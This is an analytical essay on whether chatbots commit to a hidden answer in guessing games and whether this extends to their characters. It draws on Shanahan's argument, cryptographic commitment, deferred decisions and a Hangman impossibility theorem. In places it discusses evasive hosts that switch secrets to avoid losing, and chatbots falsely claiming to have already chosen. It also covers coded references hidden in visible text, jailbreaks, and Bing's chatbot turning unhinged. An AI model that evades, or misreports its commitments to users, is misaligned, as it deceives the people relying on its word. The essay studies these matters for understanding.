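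Written out in full, the argument has five numbered premises, although the third and fifth are really conclusions from the ones before them:

1. If a host chose an object at the start of the game, the host would name that object however often someone replayed the moment of revealing it.
2. When a user regenerates a chatbot's final reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object, which also fits all its earlier answers.
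3. So the chatbot had not chosen an object.
4. The character that a chatbot plays stands to the conversation as the hidden object stands to the game.
5. So the chatbot has not settled on a single character.

Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2. Premise 1 assumes an honest host with a decent memory, since a host who lies or forgets could choose a tortoise and announce a crocodile. For human hosts, premise 1 is also only a thought experiment, because nobody can return a person to the exact state they were in a minute ago. Software can restore a chatbot's earlier context exactly.

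Premise 2 is a factual claim. Shanahan and colleagues present it as a consequence of the way chatbots generate text and report no trials of their own, though other researchers have since run some. Premise 3 also has some support that doesn't depend on regeneration, since ChatGPT was then a transcript-only agent. (Someone might reply that the computer's arithmetic fixes the object in advance, but that is a dispute about what counts as choosing.)

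Premise 4 is an analogy, and the paper devotes two sentences to it. The argument matters mostly because of this premise, since few people care whether a chatbot has really thought of an object in a game of twenty questions.

### A game with eight animals

Suppose the chatbot is the host and must choose one of eight animals: a horse, a whale, a bat, an eagle, a penguin, a crocodile, a tortoise or a salmon. It says it has thought of one, and the guesser asks three questions.

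| Question | Answer | Animals that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a mammal? | No | Eagle, penguin, crocodile, tortoise, salmon |
| Is it a bird? | No | Crocodile, tortoise, salmon |
| Does it have legs? | Yes | Crocodile, tortoise |

The guesser gives up and asks for the answer. Assume the model initially gave all eight candidates equal probability, so it now gives the crocodile and the tortoise 1/2 each. The guesser regenerates the final reply ten times and gets the tortoise six times and the crocodile four times.

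A host who had chosen the tortoise or the crocodile would have named that animal all ten times. A host who had chosen neither could also name the same animal all ten times, but the chance of this is only 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 500.

The guesser could regenerate an earlier reply instead. If the chatbot has chosen nothing and each animal is equally likely, the third answer has a one-in-three chance of being "no", which would leave only the salmon. A host who had chosen the tortoise would say "yes" every time.

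Playing new games can't distinguish a host who secretly picks at random from one who follows the mixture formula exactly, as the comparison with Wheeler's guests showed. The difference appears only when someone replays a single game.

The replay test is also better at ruling out a choice than at establishing one. A model that gives the tortoise a final probability of 95% would name it ten times in a row about 60% of the time without having chosen anything.

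The test also stops working once only one animal fits. If the guesser had asked whether the animal has a shell and the chatbot had said "yes", every regeneration should name the tortoise, whether or not the chatbot had chosen it at the start. Stafford's *"Yes, and" mode. Understanding language models as improv* retells the argument and says that a correct answer exists only once the chatbot confirms the guess. That is slightly too strong, because here the visible answers would rule out every animal but the tortoise before anyone named it, even if nobody had picked it.

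### The footnote about hidden notes

Shanahan and colleagues concede in a footnote that a chatbot's failure to commit is "easily overcome". The chatbot could record an object in an internal monologue that the user doesn't see, or in encoded form in the visible conversation.

In the animal game, the chatbot might write "tortoise" in hidden reasoning that stays in the context. Or it might tell the guesser, "I have thought of an animal (reference: UPSUPJTF)", where the reference is "tortoise" with each letter moved forward one place in the alphabet. Either way, every regeneration starts from text that includes the note, so a model that follows the note will name the tortoise every time.

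This concession restricts premise 3 to chatbots that keep no such note. The failure to commit is then a fact about how particular products handle text, which developers can change, rather than about language models in general. The concession also makes the replay test more informative, because if no chatbot could pass, ChatGPT's failure would reveal little about ChatGPT.

The footnote is a bigger problem for the step from objects to characters. If a note in the context can commit a chatbot to an object, a note about a character should be able to commit it, at least partly, to that character. Most commercial chatbots already have such a note, because the developer's instructions describe the assistant before the user types anything. Shanahan and colleagues reply in effect that this description is "necessarily brief", and that the conversation extends or overwrites it. That is true, but the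 object in their game has no description at all. A closer parallel would be a game in which the host's instructions begin "The animal is a reptile".

### A dream that nobody had

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described an earlier game in which the answers create a story and the guesser also ends up with a theory about a person. Guru George (1997) quotes the account at length in a mailing-list post, *Psychedelics, dreams, and a party game*.

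One player, the dupe, leaves the room, believing that someone will tell the other guests about a recent dream. The dupe then has to reconstruct the dream by asking yes/no questions, and psychoanalyse and identify the dreamer. In fact nobody tells a dream. The guests answer "yes" if the last letter of the question is in the first half of the alphabet and "no" otherwise, unless that would contradict an earlier answer.

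For example, "Was there a bicycle?" ends in E, so the answer is "yes". "Was there a nun?" ends in N, so the answer is "no". "Did the dream contain no vehicle?" also ends in E, but "yes" would contradict the first answer, so the guests say "no".

Eventually the dupe decides that the dreamer must be deeply disturbed, and the guests reply that the dupe is the dream's author. Dennett thought this was only partly right, because the dupe's questions supplied all the material, including three gorillas in a rowboat with a nun, but nobody had planned the story. He called it "an illusion with no illusionist". The guests have even less in mind than those at Wheeler's party, who each had to think of a word that fitted the earlier answers.

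Dennett's game makes the step from hidden answers to characters more plausible, because the dupe forms a detailed view of a dreamer who does not exist. A chatbot's personality could seem just as definite to a user even if nothing had settled it beforehand.

The game also shows that the replay test can miss the fact that nobody chose a dream in advance, and that rewording a question can reveal it. If someone rewound the party and the dupe asked "Was there a nun?" again, the guests would say "no" every time, just as they would if there were a real dream without a nun. But if the dupe had asked "Was there a nun in the dream?", they would have said "yes", because the last letter, M, is in the first half of the alphabet.

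Dennett used the game to explain hallucinations. On his account, the brain keeps asking questions about what is out there but gets arbitrary answers, so the story that results reflects the person's own worries and hopes. For example, a hunter on the last day of the season keeps looking for a deer and finally sees one where there is only a black cow.

A chatbot's user similarly supplies much of the text, but the chatbot's own lines also affect what it says next. Derek Shiller, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, conjectures that this is how Bing's chatbot came to declare its love for the journalist Kevin Roose. Its early replies may have been a little longer and had more emojis than the model would otherwise have predicted. Like the prankster's rude lines, those replies would have made similar ones more likely, until an unhinged speaker became the most likely source of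 the text. Dennett's guests can't escalate this way because they consult earlier answers only to avoid contradicting them.

### Where objects and characters differ

A request to think of an object gives no reason to pick a tortoise over a crocodile. If the host is instead told to think of the capital of France, it has no choice to make, and every regeneration will produce Paris. An assistant's character falls between these extremes, because instructions and training determine part of it.

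Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe post-training as refining one character, the Assistant. They still think in terms of probabilities, suggesting, for instance, that training a model to give wrong answers to medical questions raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious or sarcastic. But on their account, the model already strongly favours one type of speaker when a user starts talking to it.

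Even if one character is much more likely than the others, the model has not chosen it, but this matters less because repeated draws will usually give the same character. With eight equally likely characters, two independent draws will differ 87.5% of the time. If one character has a probability of 93% and the other seven have 1% each, two draws will differ only about 13% of the time.

#### Different words from the same speaker

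*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) argues for the same conclusion as the 2023 paper directly from the random sampling of tokens, without the guessing game.

Randomness alone doesn't establish this, because one person with changeable moods might answer "How are you?" with "Fine, thanks" on one occasion and "I've been better" on another. The hidden animal can't be both a tortoise and a crocodile, so the equivalent for a character would be two regenerations that can't both be true of one speaker, such as one that describes a childhood by the sea and another that says the speaker has never seen the sea.

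#### Some traits settled, others open

Shanahan and colleagues themselves describe a part of a character that regeneration leaves unchanged. They imagine an assistant whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which therefore says that France are the champions. They propose regenerating the answer to distinguish this sort of error from invention. A chatbot's answers vary widely in meaning when it is making something up, but vary little when it plays someone with a settled false belief. Regeneration would therefore show that this belief is fixed, unlike the hidden object in twenty questions.

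Other traits, such as the speaker's politics, can be unsettled, like the unchosen animal. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a model trained mostly on libertarian texts and a few socialist ones. It will usually continue "taxation is" with "theft" and occasionally with "just", and it can predict both kinds of text without taking a side. Shiller also gave the prompt "I think taxation is" to Mixtral 8x7b, a real model, and its fifty most probable continuations covered a range of opinions.

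Instructions can settle some facts about a character and leave others open. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses the prompt "You are a pirate", which reliably produces the clichés of pirate speech but specifies little else about the pirate's psychology. A user who regenerated the pirate's replies would probably find that they all used pirate speech but gave the pirate several different home ports.

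This makes premise 5 ambiguous. It could mean that every trait is open, which the World Cup example contradicts, or that at least one trait is open, which is surely true but much less surprising. Stafford takes the stronger reading, moving from the unchosen object to personality and intentions with the words "so with everything else about the AI", but the game doesn't justify that generalization.

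#### Characters without a list

Characters can differ by degree and blend together, unlike the eight animals, which are separate items that each answer either keeps or rules out. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports experiments that pushed a model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with the assistant. In one example, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was playing an engineer. Without the push, it mixed the two roles, replying that it was a large language model but also an engineer. With the push, it denied being a language model.

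A distribution can represent this if it covers a continuous range. Suppose friendliness runs from 0 to 10, and the best initial estimate of a speaker's friendliness is 5, give or take 2. Each of the speaker's lines suggests 8, also give or take 2. If the uncertainties follow bell curves, Bayes' rule moves the estimate to 6.5, give or take 1.4, after one line, and to 7.4, give or take 0.9, after four. The range narrows, but it never shrinks to a single value as the list of animals can. The weighted-average formula still applies, with an integral in place of the sum, but the image of a set that loses members with each answer no longer fits.

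A character can also change during a conversation, whereas a host in twenty questions who switches from a tortoise to a salmon mid-game has broken the rules. Keeling and Street distinguish gradual drift, in which an assistant acquires new habits, from a sudden change after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a chatbot abandon its rules. They suggest that a jailbreak may replace one character with another.

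#### Many characters or one unfinished one

All these regenerations could also be explained by a single character with some details missing, rather than the many characters Shanahan and colleagues describe. This explanation wouldn't work for the animal, because no animal is just a reptile with legs. But fictional characters are always incomplete. A novel may never mention whether its heroine can swim, and readers still think of her as one character.

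Keeling and Street hold a similar view. They argue that a character is a pattern that develops in the exchange between user and model, and that characters the model could play but hasn't yet played are "merely potential". Regenerating a response can't show which of the two descriptions is correct, since both allow the heroine to swim in some continuations and not in others.

### What survives of the analogy

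Part of the conclusion doesn't depend on an analogy. If a character includes what the speaker has in mind, the character in the guessing game is already unsettled. After three answers, the conversation fits both a host who is thinking of a tortoise and one who is thinking of a crocodile. Regenerating the reply sometimes produces one and sometimes the other, so the answers don't come from one fully specified host.

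But those two hosts could have exactly the same values, opinions and manners. With Bing, the difference was between a polite search assistant and a rejected lover. The fact that a chatbot hasn't chosen the tortoise during a game is very weak evidence that it also hasn't settled which of two such different characters it is playing.

The game does support a conditional claim about transcript-only agents. If neither the context nor the training settles some fact about the speaker, then different regenerations can settle it differently, and the conversation up to that point contains no hidden answer. Twenty questions meets this condition because it asks for an arbitrary choice. A chatbot's honesty or politics may also meet it, depending on the chatbot and the conversation, and finding out requires regenerating replies that bear on that trait.

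## What counts as having a hidden answer

Premise 3 of the twenty-questions argument is that the chatbot had not chosen an object. Testing this requires a definition of choosing. A host has chosen, or committed to, an answer if some state that exists before the reveal determines the answer and guides the replies. The state could be a thought, a slip of paper or a line of hidden text.

A host who settles on a tortoise only when the guesser gives up had not committed to an answer during the game. A host who had only narrowed it down to "some reptile" had not committed either, because that doesn't settle which animal it is. A host who writes "tortoise" on a slip of paper and then answers by tossing a coin has recorded a choice that doesn't affect the answers. To test whether a host relies on the slip, someone could secretly swap it for one that reads "salmon". If the host does rely on it, the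 answer to "Does it have legs?" changes from "yes" to "no".

Commitment is easy to confuse with consistency, which is a property of the answers. The consistent set contains every candidate that fits everything the host has said, and the host is consistent as long as that set has at least one member. Wheeler's party guests were consistent without having committed to an answer. A committed host can also be inconsistent. Someone who is thinking of a bat and believes that bats are birds may describe a bird with fur, which leaves no candidate in the set.

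Predictability is also different from commitment. A chatbot that names a piano in 95% of games is predictable whether it picks the piano at the start or at the end. A person who opens a dictionary at random and picks a noun is committed to an answer, even though nobody could have predicted it.

A model's claim to have chosen is weaker evidence than either. "I have thought of an object" is a likely reply to the request, so a model can produce it without having chosen one. ChatGPT's voice mode claimed to have picked a number in all five games that Kocakir and Ugurdag played with it, and contradicted itself in all five.

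### Hiding and binding

Cryptographers have a stricter notion of commitment, for people who don't trust each other. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagines a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who want to toss a coin over the phone to decide who gets the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice then tosses the coin, she can tell him he lost no matter how it lands. In Blum's solution, Alice first chooses a number and sends Bob something that prevents her from changing it later but doesn't reveal it.

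Blum's method uses the remainders of squares. In a toy version, Alice picks a number from 1 to 10, say 2, squares it, and sends Bob the remainder on division by 21, which is 4. The number 5 gives the same remainder, since 25 = 21 + 4, so Bob can't tell which of the two she picked. He guesses that her number is even and wins. Alice could cheat by claiming she picked 5, which is easy to find when the divisor is as small as 21. Blum replaces 21 with the product of two 80-digit primes, which makes finding the alternative as hard as factoring the product.

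The scheme has the two properties that cryptographers require of a commitment. It is hiding, because Bob can't read Alice's choice from her message, and binding, because Alice can't change her choice afterwards. A chatbot that prints "tortoise" at the start of a game is bound to that answer but hasn't hidden it. Printing only "I have thought of an animal" is hiding but not binding, because the message is consistent with any animal the chatbot names later.

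A person who silently thinks of a tortoise has committed by the definition above, but could still switch to a salmon. Whether a hidden choice exists and guides the replies is therefore a separate question from whether the guesser can verify it. Kocakir and Ugurdag's proposed remedy, which includes publishing a scrambled fingerprint of the secret before the first guess, addresses both.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transcript-only agent can't meet two requirements at once: the conversation must leave at least two secrets open until the rules of the game single one out, and every reply must be the correct one for a single fixed secret. Suppose a tortoise and a salmon both still fit, and the guesser asks whether the animal has legs. The correct reply is "yes" for the tortoise and "no" for the salmon. But the agent works from the same text whichever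 animal is the secret, so its probability of saying "yes" is the same, and that probability can't be both 100% and 0%.

The proof assumes that the secret could be either animal. A transcript-only agent that answered as if the secret were a tortoise in every game would satisfy both conditions as Baldelli and colleagues word them, but it wouldn't hide the answer from anyone who had played before. The theorem also doesn't imply that a transcript-only agent must contradict itself, since the agent could answer "yes" or "no" at random and keep its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

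### Four hosts

It helps to compare four simple programs that could host a guessing game:

- The committed host picks an answer at random at the start and replies truthfully about it.
- The deferring host picks nothing in advance. For each question it draws a random member of the consistent set, gives the reply that this member requires, and forgets the draw. Kocakir and Ugurdag call it the "superposition host", and it is the exact mixture from the comparison with Wheeler's party.
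- The memoryless host gives a reply that would be plausible as the first answer of a game, and ignores everything it has said before.
- The evasive host gives whichever reply keeps the most candidates alive.

Programming students know the evasive host as Evil Hangman. In ordinary Hangman, one player picks a secret word and shows its length, and the other guesses letters. The first player reveals every place where a guessed letter occurs, and the guesser can afford only a limited number of misses. Stanford's *Assignment 1* (2014) asks students to write a program that never picks a word. Suppose that English has only nine four-letter words and the guesser tries E:

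| What the program could reveal | Words that would remain |
|---|---|
| No E | ALLY, COOL, GOOD |
| E in second place | BETA, DEAL |
| E in third place | FLEW, IBEX |
| E in first and fourth place | ELSE |
| E in fourth place | HOPE |

The program reports a miss, because that keeps three words. If the guesser then tries O, it reveals two Os and keeps COOL and GOOD. When the guesses run out, it displays any remaining word as the one it "chose".

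Barbay and Subercaseaux (2020) show that this greedy rule can be arbitrarily bad at evading the guesser. Take a dictionary with five words that start with A and otherwise contain only Bs and Cs, such as ABBC, plus DDDD, EEEE, FFFF and GGGG. If the guesser tries A, the greedy program keeps the five A-words, and the guesser finishes with B and C without a miss. A program that kept the other four words instead could force four misses. Barbay and Subercaseaux also prove that perfect evasion is computationally hard in general, but a host doesn't need to evade perfectly to gain an advantage.

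Mathematicians have studied guessing games in which the responder may have no fixed secret. Stanisław Ulam asked how many yes/no questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the responder may lie once. According to *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007), the responder need not think of a number in advance, so long as some number always fits all but at most one of the answers. *Two-batch liar games on a general bounded channel* (2009) likewise treats a responder who may change the number at any time as equivalent to one who chooses at the start.

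A responder who has picked a number and one who hasn't are equivalent in that problem because it concerns a guaranteed number of questions. A strategy that finds every possible number within that limit also works against a responder who hasn't picked one, since their answers always match what an honest responder would have said for some number. The two differ in the average number of questions needed, because a responder who hasn't picked a number can make every game as long as the guesser's worst case.

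### Deciding late with the same odds

The deferring host is much harder to detect. Suppose there are four equally likely objects, a piano, a clock, a kettle and a lamp, and the guesser asks "Is it a musical instrument?" and then gives up. The committed host picks each object with probability 1/4 before the game starts, and that pick determines its answers. The deferring host says "yes" only if it draws the piano, and can then name only the piano. Otherwise it says "no" and names one of the other three at random.

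| Game | Committed host | Deferring host |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", then piano | 1/4 | 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 |
| "No", then clock | 1/4 | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 |
| "No", then kettle | 1/4 | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 |
| "No", then lamp | 1/4 | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 |

These are all the possible games, and both hosts produce each of them equally often. But the deferring host has to get the proportions right, which the coin-tossing guests at Wheeler's party failed to do.

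The same thing happens in longer games. Suppose the answers cut the consistent set from 1,000 objects to 400 and then to 50, and the host finally names a kettle. For the deferring host, the probability of this sequence is 400/1,000 × 50/400 × 1/50 = 1/1,000. The intermediate numbers cancel, which leaves the probability that a committed host would have picked the kettle at the start. If some objects are more likely than others, the combined probability of the objects in each set replaces the count, and the intermediate terms still cancel.

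Computer scientists call this the principle of deferred decisions. MIT's course notes *Yao's Minimax Principle* state that making all the random choices in advance is the same as making them when the algorithm needs them. *Principle of Deferred Decisions & Stable Matchings* (McGregor, 2020) applies the principle to clock solitaire. The player deals a shuffled pack into 13 piles of four, one for each rank, and takes a card from the king pile. Each card's rank determines which pile the player draws from next, and the player wins by drawing all 52 cards.

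McGregor shows that this happens only if the last card is a king. To find the probability of that, one can pretend that each card gets its face only when the player turns it over, since following every possible shuffle through the piles would be hopeless. Every unseen card is then equally likely at each turn, so the last one is a king with probability 4/52, or 1/13.

So a perfectly consistent game is no evidence that the host committed to an answer rather than deferred the choice. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should still think so after a hundred consistent games.

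Consistent answers can be evidence that the host has made a choice if the host couldn't stay consistent without having made one. A person who answers questions about a secret five-digit number without a mistake almost certainly has one in mind, because hardly anyone could work out after each question which of thousands of numbers fit all the earlier answers. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that current language models also struggle with this kind of deduction. The evidence is weaker in twenty questions, because a host who hasn't chosen an object only has to think of something familiar that fits a handful of answers.

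### A simulation with 27,216 secrets

Kocakir and Ugurdag measured how the four hosts differ in Bulls-and-Cows. The secret is a number of five different digits that doesn't start with zero, which allows 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possibilities. After each guess the host reports how many digits are in the right place (+) and how many are in the secret but in a different place (−). If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and 45987 scores −2. The simulated guesser always picked a random member of the consistent set.

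With an honest host, that set shrinks quickly. Its median size was 3,864 after one guess, 542 after two, 53.5 after three and 5 after four. A host that ignores its earlier answers can avoid contradicting itself by luck in the first few turns, but almost any later reply will conflict with the earlier ones. The memoryless host had contradicted itself in 12% of games after two turns, 52% after four, 79% after five and all of them by turn seven.

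Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated hosts that behave like the deferring host on most turns and like the memoryless host on the rest:

| Share of turns on which the host respects its earlier answers | Games with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| 95% | 12% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 80% | 41% |

A contradiction is permanent, because later answers can only remove candidates. A host that lapses on one turn in twenty will lapse at least once in about 26% of six-turn games. The contradiction rate is lower because many lapses are harmless, especially early, when hundreds or thousands of candidates remain. The percentages are a rough guide, because these hosts lapse independently on each turn, whereas a real chatbot might lapse mostly late in long games.

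The three hosts that never contradict themselves played 300 games each:

| Host | Average number of guesses | Shortest game | Longest game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 5.92 | 3 | 8 |
| Deferring | 5.92 | 2 | 8 |
| Evasive | 8.37 | 7 | 10 |

The principle of deferred decisions guarantees that the committed and deferring hosts will match in the long run, so their match here is mainly a check that the program works. With 300 games each, agreement to two decimal places is partly luck. The evasive host, which used the greedy rule from Evil Hangman, made games 41% longer.

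Kocakir and Ugurdag conclude that checking for consistency can't rule out an evasive host. That is true of any single game, but over several games a guesser could count how many go past seven guesses. At most about one in ten games with an honest host did, so the probability of three in a row would be roughly 1 in 1,000. With the evasive host, 298 of the 300 games went past seven guesses. This method wouldn't expose the deferring host, however many games the guesser played.

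### When an invisible difference matters

Even if the deferring host gives every guesser the same odds as the committed one, it matters which of them is playing, partly because a guesser who can't verify a commitment has no protection against evasion. Stanford's handout describes a guesser with one guess left who sees DO–BLE, which could be "doable" or "double". The guesser wins half the time against a committed opponent who is equally likely to have picked either word, but always loses to an evasive opponent, who will claim to have picked the other one.

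The Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* (2021), which apply to licensed online gambling in Britain, prohibit games that adjust the chance of winning according to earlier payouts. If a game has a fixed layout, such as a map with hidden prizes, the winning spots should not move during play unless the rules allow it. The standards also forbid swapping one losing result for another that looks like a near miss. The swap doesn't change what the player loses in that round, but it gives a false idea of how likely a win is.

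The difference also matters to anyone who relies on the host's word. If a chatbot tells a guesser, "No, I'd already decided on the kettle," when it was deferring the choice, its statement is false even though the game was fair. Kocakir and Ugurdag make the same point about "I have picked a number" and argue that an assistant with nowhere to keep a secret should admit this before the first guess.

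Baldelli and colleagues describe a more practical case in which a medical student practises diagnosis on a chatbot that plays a patient with a hidden illness. An ideal deferring patient would not harm the student, because its symptoms would always fit some illness and occur in realistic proportions. But a student who trusts that the illness is fixed has no reason to look for contradictions, and may blame their own reasoning when the symptoms are muddled.

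People seem to treat settled and unsettled outcomes differently even when the odds are the same, but the evidence conflicts on which they prefer. The law review article *Uncertainty Revisited* reports that people are more willing to bet on a future roll of a die than on a past one. *Agency Affects Adults', But Not Children's, Guessing Preferences*, by Harris, Rowley and colleagues, cites research in which adults and children preferred to guess after the die had landed out of sight.

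The equal odds hold only for a single run of each game, so someone can still tell the two hosts apart by replaying from the same state, even with a different question in each replay. Suppose the host has said that its object is not a musical instrument, and someone makes three copies of the conversation and asks one question in each: "Is it the clock?", "Is it the kettle?" and "Is it the lamp?" A committed host says "yes" in exactly one copy. A deferring host says "yes" in each copy with probability 1/3, independently of the others, so it gives exactly one "yes" only 44% of the time. It denies all three objects 30% of the time and confirms two or more the remaining 26%.

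## Does determinism give the chatbot a commitment after all?

Those percentages assume that the program draws fresh random numbers in each copy of the conversation. At temperature zero it draws none, so the text alone determines every reply. Suppose a chatbot has just written "I have thought of an animal." If someone asks "What is it?" and then returns to the same point to ask again, the reply will be the same. One could argue that the chatbot therefore already has an animal, in the way that a function has a value. The rule "square the number and add one" gives 50 for 7, whether or not anyone has worked it out.

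If this is right, the second premise of the twenty-questions argument is false of such a chatbot, because regenerating the last reply always produces the same object. A fixed random seed would have the same effect at higher temperatures. Programs usually get their random numbers from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same series, so a chatbot that restarted from it would repeat itself exactly.

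Within months of ChatGPT's release, the blog post *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* (2023) led to an online exchange about a chatbot that has to think of a number and say "Ready". One participant thought that later questions would influence the number even at temperature zero, but made an exception for a model that writes both sides of the game. In that case no outside question can change the game, so the text up to "Ready" determines the ending.

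### A tendency to give one answer

A fixed reply to one question is a weak way of having an answer. A stronger version of the objection appeals to dispositional commitment, a settled tendency to give one answer if asked, without any record of having chosen it. Most people have never considered whether a piano is heavier than a kettle, but they would say that it is, on any day and however someone worded the question. Perhaps a chatbot can have a hidden animal in this sense.

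Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, come close to this view. They gave a model ten numbered candidates and told it to select one secretly. After each question and answer, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had selected. They call the probabilities of the ten possible replies the model's "internal belief state" and treat the most probable number as its current target. On this definition a chatbot always has a target, but Luo and colleagues found that the target changes during the game, even at temperature zero.

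Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, set a higher standard. They studied models that write out some working before giving a yes/no verdict, and defined a score for each point in the working:

δ = log P("yes" wording) − log P("no" wording)

The two probabilities are those the model would give to specified wordings of the verdict if the verdict came next. A model has committed once δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, or odds of about 88 to 12, provided δ keeps favouring that answer until the verdict appears. The margin may fall below 2 in the meantime.

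By this standard, a constant reply at temperature zero is not enough for commitment. A chatbot that gave the tortoise a probability of 13% and the other seven animals slightly less would still name the tortoise every time. Zhang and colleagues call inferences from such constancy tautological. If a program always takes the most probable token, stopping it halfway through a reply and restarting it reproduces the rest of the reply, even if the model was almost evenly balanced between answers until the last word.

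Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, separates the two questions by keeping the temperature at zero until the user asks for the secret number, then raising it for the final reply. Every game is identical up to that point, so if the final replies differ, the difference must come from sampling the final reply, not from a different number chosen earlier in each game.

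This reasoning doesn't rule out a choice that is the same in every game, such as a strong tendency to say 8, but Shkolnikov's experiment also addresses that possibility. Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two models whose weights are public, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked for the choice, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. In another version, the instructions stated that the secret choice was option 8, and the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. So the models could use a secret that was in the context, and their answers without one showed no comparably strong tendency.

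Shkolnikov objects to Luo and colleagues' talk of drifting beliefs because asking the model about its choice adds new text, and the reply shows only what the model favours after reading that text. The two sides partly mean different things. Luo and colleagues measure a real tendency that can change between turns, but such a change doesn't show that the model chose one option and later abandoned it.

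### The impossibility theorem

The theorem in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* seems to rule out any hidden commitment in a transcript-only agent, whatever its temperature. Whether it does depends on the exact definitions. Let xₜ be the user's message in round t, yₜ the reply, and Hₜ the whole conversation up to the end of that round. Let D be the set of possible secrets. Baldelli and colleagues then define four things:

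- A public-only chat agent draws each reply from a distribution π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ), which depends only on the visible conversation. This is a transcript-only agent.
- In a private state interactive task, the agent privately chooses a secret s from D at the start. A deterministic rule R gives the correct reply in each round, R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ).
- An agent has hidden-state consistency if all its replies are correct for some fixed s in D.
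- An agent has public underdetermination if, until the rules of the game single out s, at least one other secret is compatible with the conversation.

The theorem is that no public-only chat agent can guarantee both properties.

The proof generalizes the earlier example with the tortoise and the salmon. If two secrets, s and s′, both fit Hₜ₋₁ but require different replies to xₜ, the single distribution π can't be right for both. Answering at random doesn't help, because a random reply will sometimes be wrong.

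The argument's weak point is its assumption that the same conversation could occur with either secret. Hidden-state consistency only requires the replies to be correct for *some* fixed secret, so an agent can satisfy it even if each conversation could occur with only one secret.

#### A host that counts letters

A host could number the eight animals from 0 to 7, in the order horse, whale, bat, eagle, penguin, crocodile, tortoise, salmon. It would then count the letters in the user's first message, divide by eight and use the remainder to pick an animal. "Think of an animal" has 15 letters, so the remainder is 7 and the host picks the salmon. "Please think of an animal" has 21 letters, so the remainder is 5 and the host picks the crocodile.

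The host stores nothing between turns and looks only at the visible conversation. Each time a question arrives, it counts the letters in the first message again, gets the same animal and answers truthfully about it. If the animal is the salmon, the host says that it is neither a mammal nor a bird. The crocodile and the tortoise also fit those answers, so the conversation satisfies public underdetermination. All the replies are correct for the salmon, so the host also has hidden-state consistency.

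The letter-counting host, like the host that picks a tortoise in every game, is a counterexample to the theorem as Baldelli and colleagues state it. But its animal varies with the opening message, and a guesser who doesn't know the rule would find it hard to predict. It would pass any replay test, including one that changed the questions. However, the same opening message always produces the same animal, so a user who reuses an opening will know the answer the second time.

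A defender of the theorem might reply that the task's definition requires the secret to be chosen before the user's first message, so a secret computed from that message doesn't count. But the host that always picks a tortoise meets this requirement. Excluding both hosts requires a further assumption, such as that the agent chooses the secret by chance or must be able to host the game with any secret in D. The proof reaches only the weaker conclusion that consistency must fail "for some secret".

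Kocakir and Ugurdag restate the theorem for their number game and add that, until the program samples its next reply, nothing determines which of two secrets that reply will fit. This is true of a host that answers at random but false of the letter-counting host, whose rule determines the reply in advance.

#### The part of the theorem that stands

A narrower result still holds when chance selects a secret and the visible conversation contains no trace of which one. If two secrets, s and s′, both still have nonzero probability given the conversation, an agent that sees only the transcript can't be certain to answer correctly a question whose answer differs between them. Its reply depends only on the conversation and fresh randomness, and neither carries information about the earlier selection.

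One can also calculate how often it will be wrong. Say that the crocodile, the tortoise and the salmon are equally likely to be the lost secret, and the guesser asks whether the animal has legs. An agent that always says "yes" is wrong when the secret was the salmon, which is one time in three. An agent that says "yes" two-thirds of the time, in proportion to the animals that have legs, is wrong more often:

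2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9

In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 to host a game of Hangman, and it did not keep the same secret word throughout. A summary of the model's hidden reasoning showed that it picked GALAXY in the first turn. When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the reasoning referred to JUNGLE instead, and the chatbot said "no". Both words have six letters, so the row of blanks fitted either.

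The theorem applies only if the conversation contains no trace of the secret. If a chatbot picks an animal by chance and prints a coded reference to it, different animals lead to different conversations, so the theorem does not apply. Nor would it apply if a host worked out its animal from the wording of its own first reply, because chance would then affect the secret through words that everyone can see, although few people would recognise them as a clue.

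### Why temperature zero is not enough

The letter-counting host shows that a transcript-only agent can have a hidden answer that meets the definition of commitment. The first message and the rule determine the animal at the start of the game, and the host uses that animal to produce every reply. A chatbot at temperature zero also has a settled answer, in a sense, because the text determines what it would name. But nothing guarantees that it uses that object to answer the questions.

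Even a model that follows the mixture formula perfectly can fail in this way. Suppose the chatbot has said its animal is not a mammal or a bird, and the model now gives salmon a probability of 40%, crocodile 35% and tortoise 25%.

| What the user asks next | Probabilities | Reply at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| "What is it?" | Salmon 40%, crocodile 35%, tortoise 25% | Salmon |
| "Does it have legs?" | Yes 60%, no 40% | Yes |
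| "Does it have legs?" and then "What is it?" | Crocodile 58%, tortoise 42% | Crocodile |

The salmon is the most likely single animal, but most of the probability belongs to animals with legs. So the chatbot would name a salmon if the user asked for its animal now, but would say "yes" if the user asked whether the animal has legs. It never contradicts itself within a conversation, because the "yes" becomes part of the text and rules out the salmon. The animal it would have named before the question played no part in the answer.

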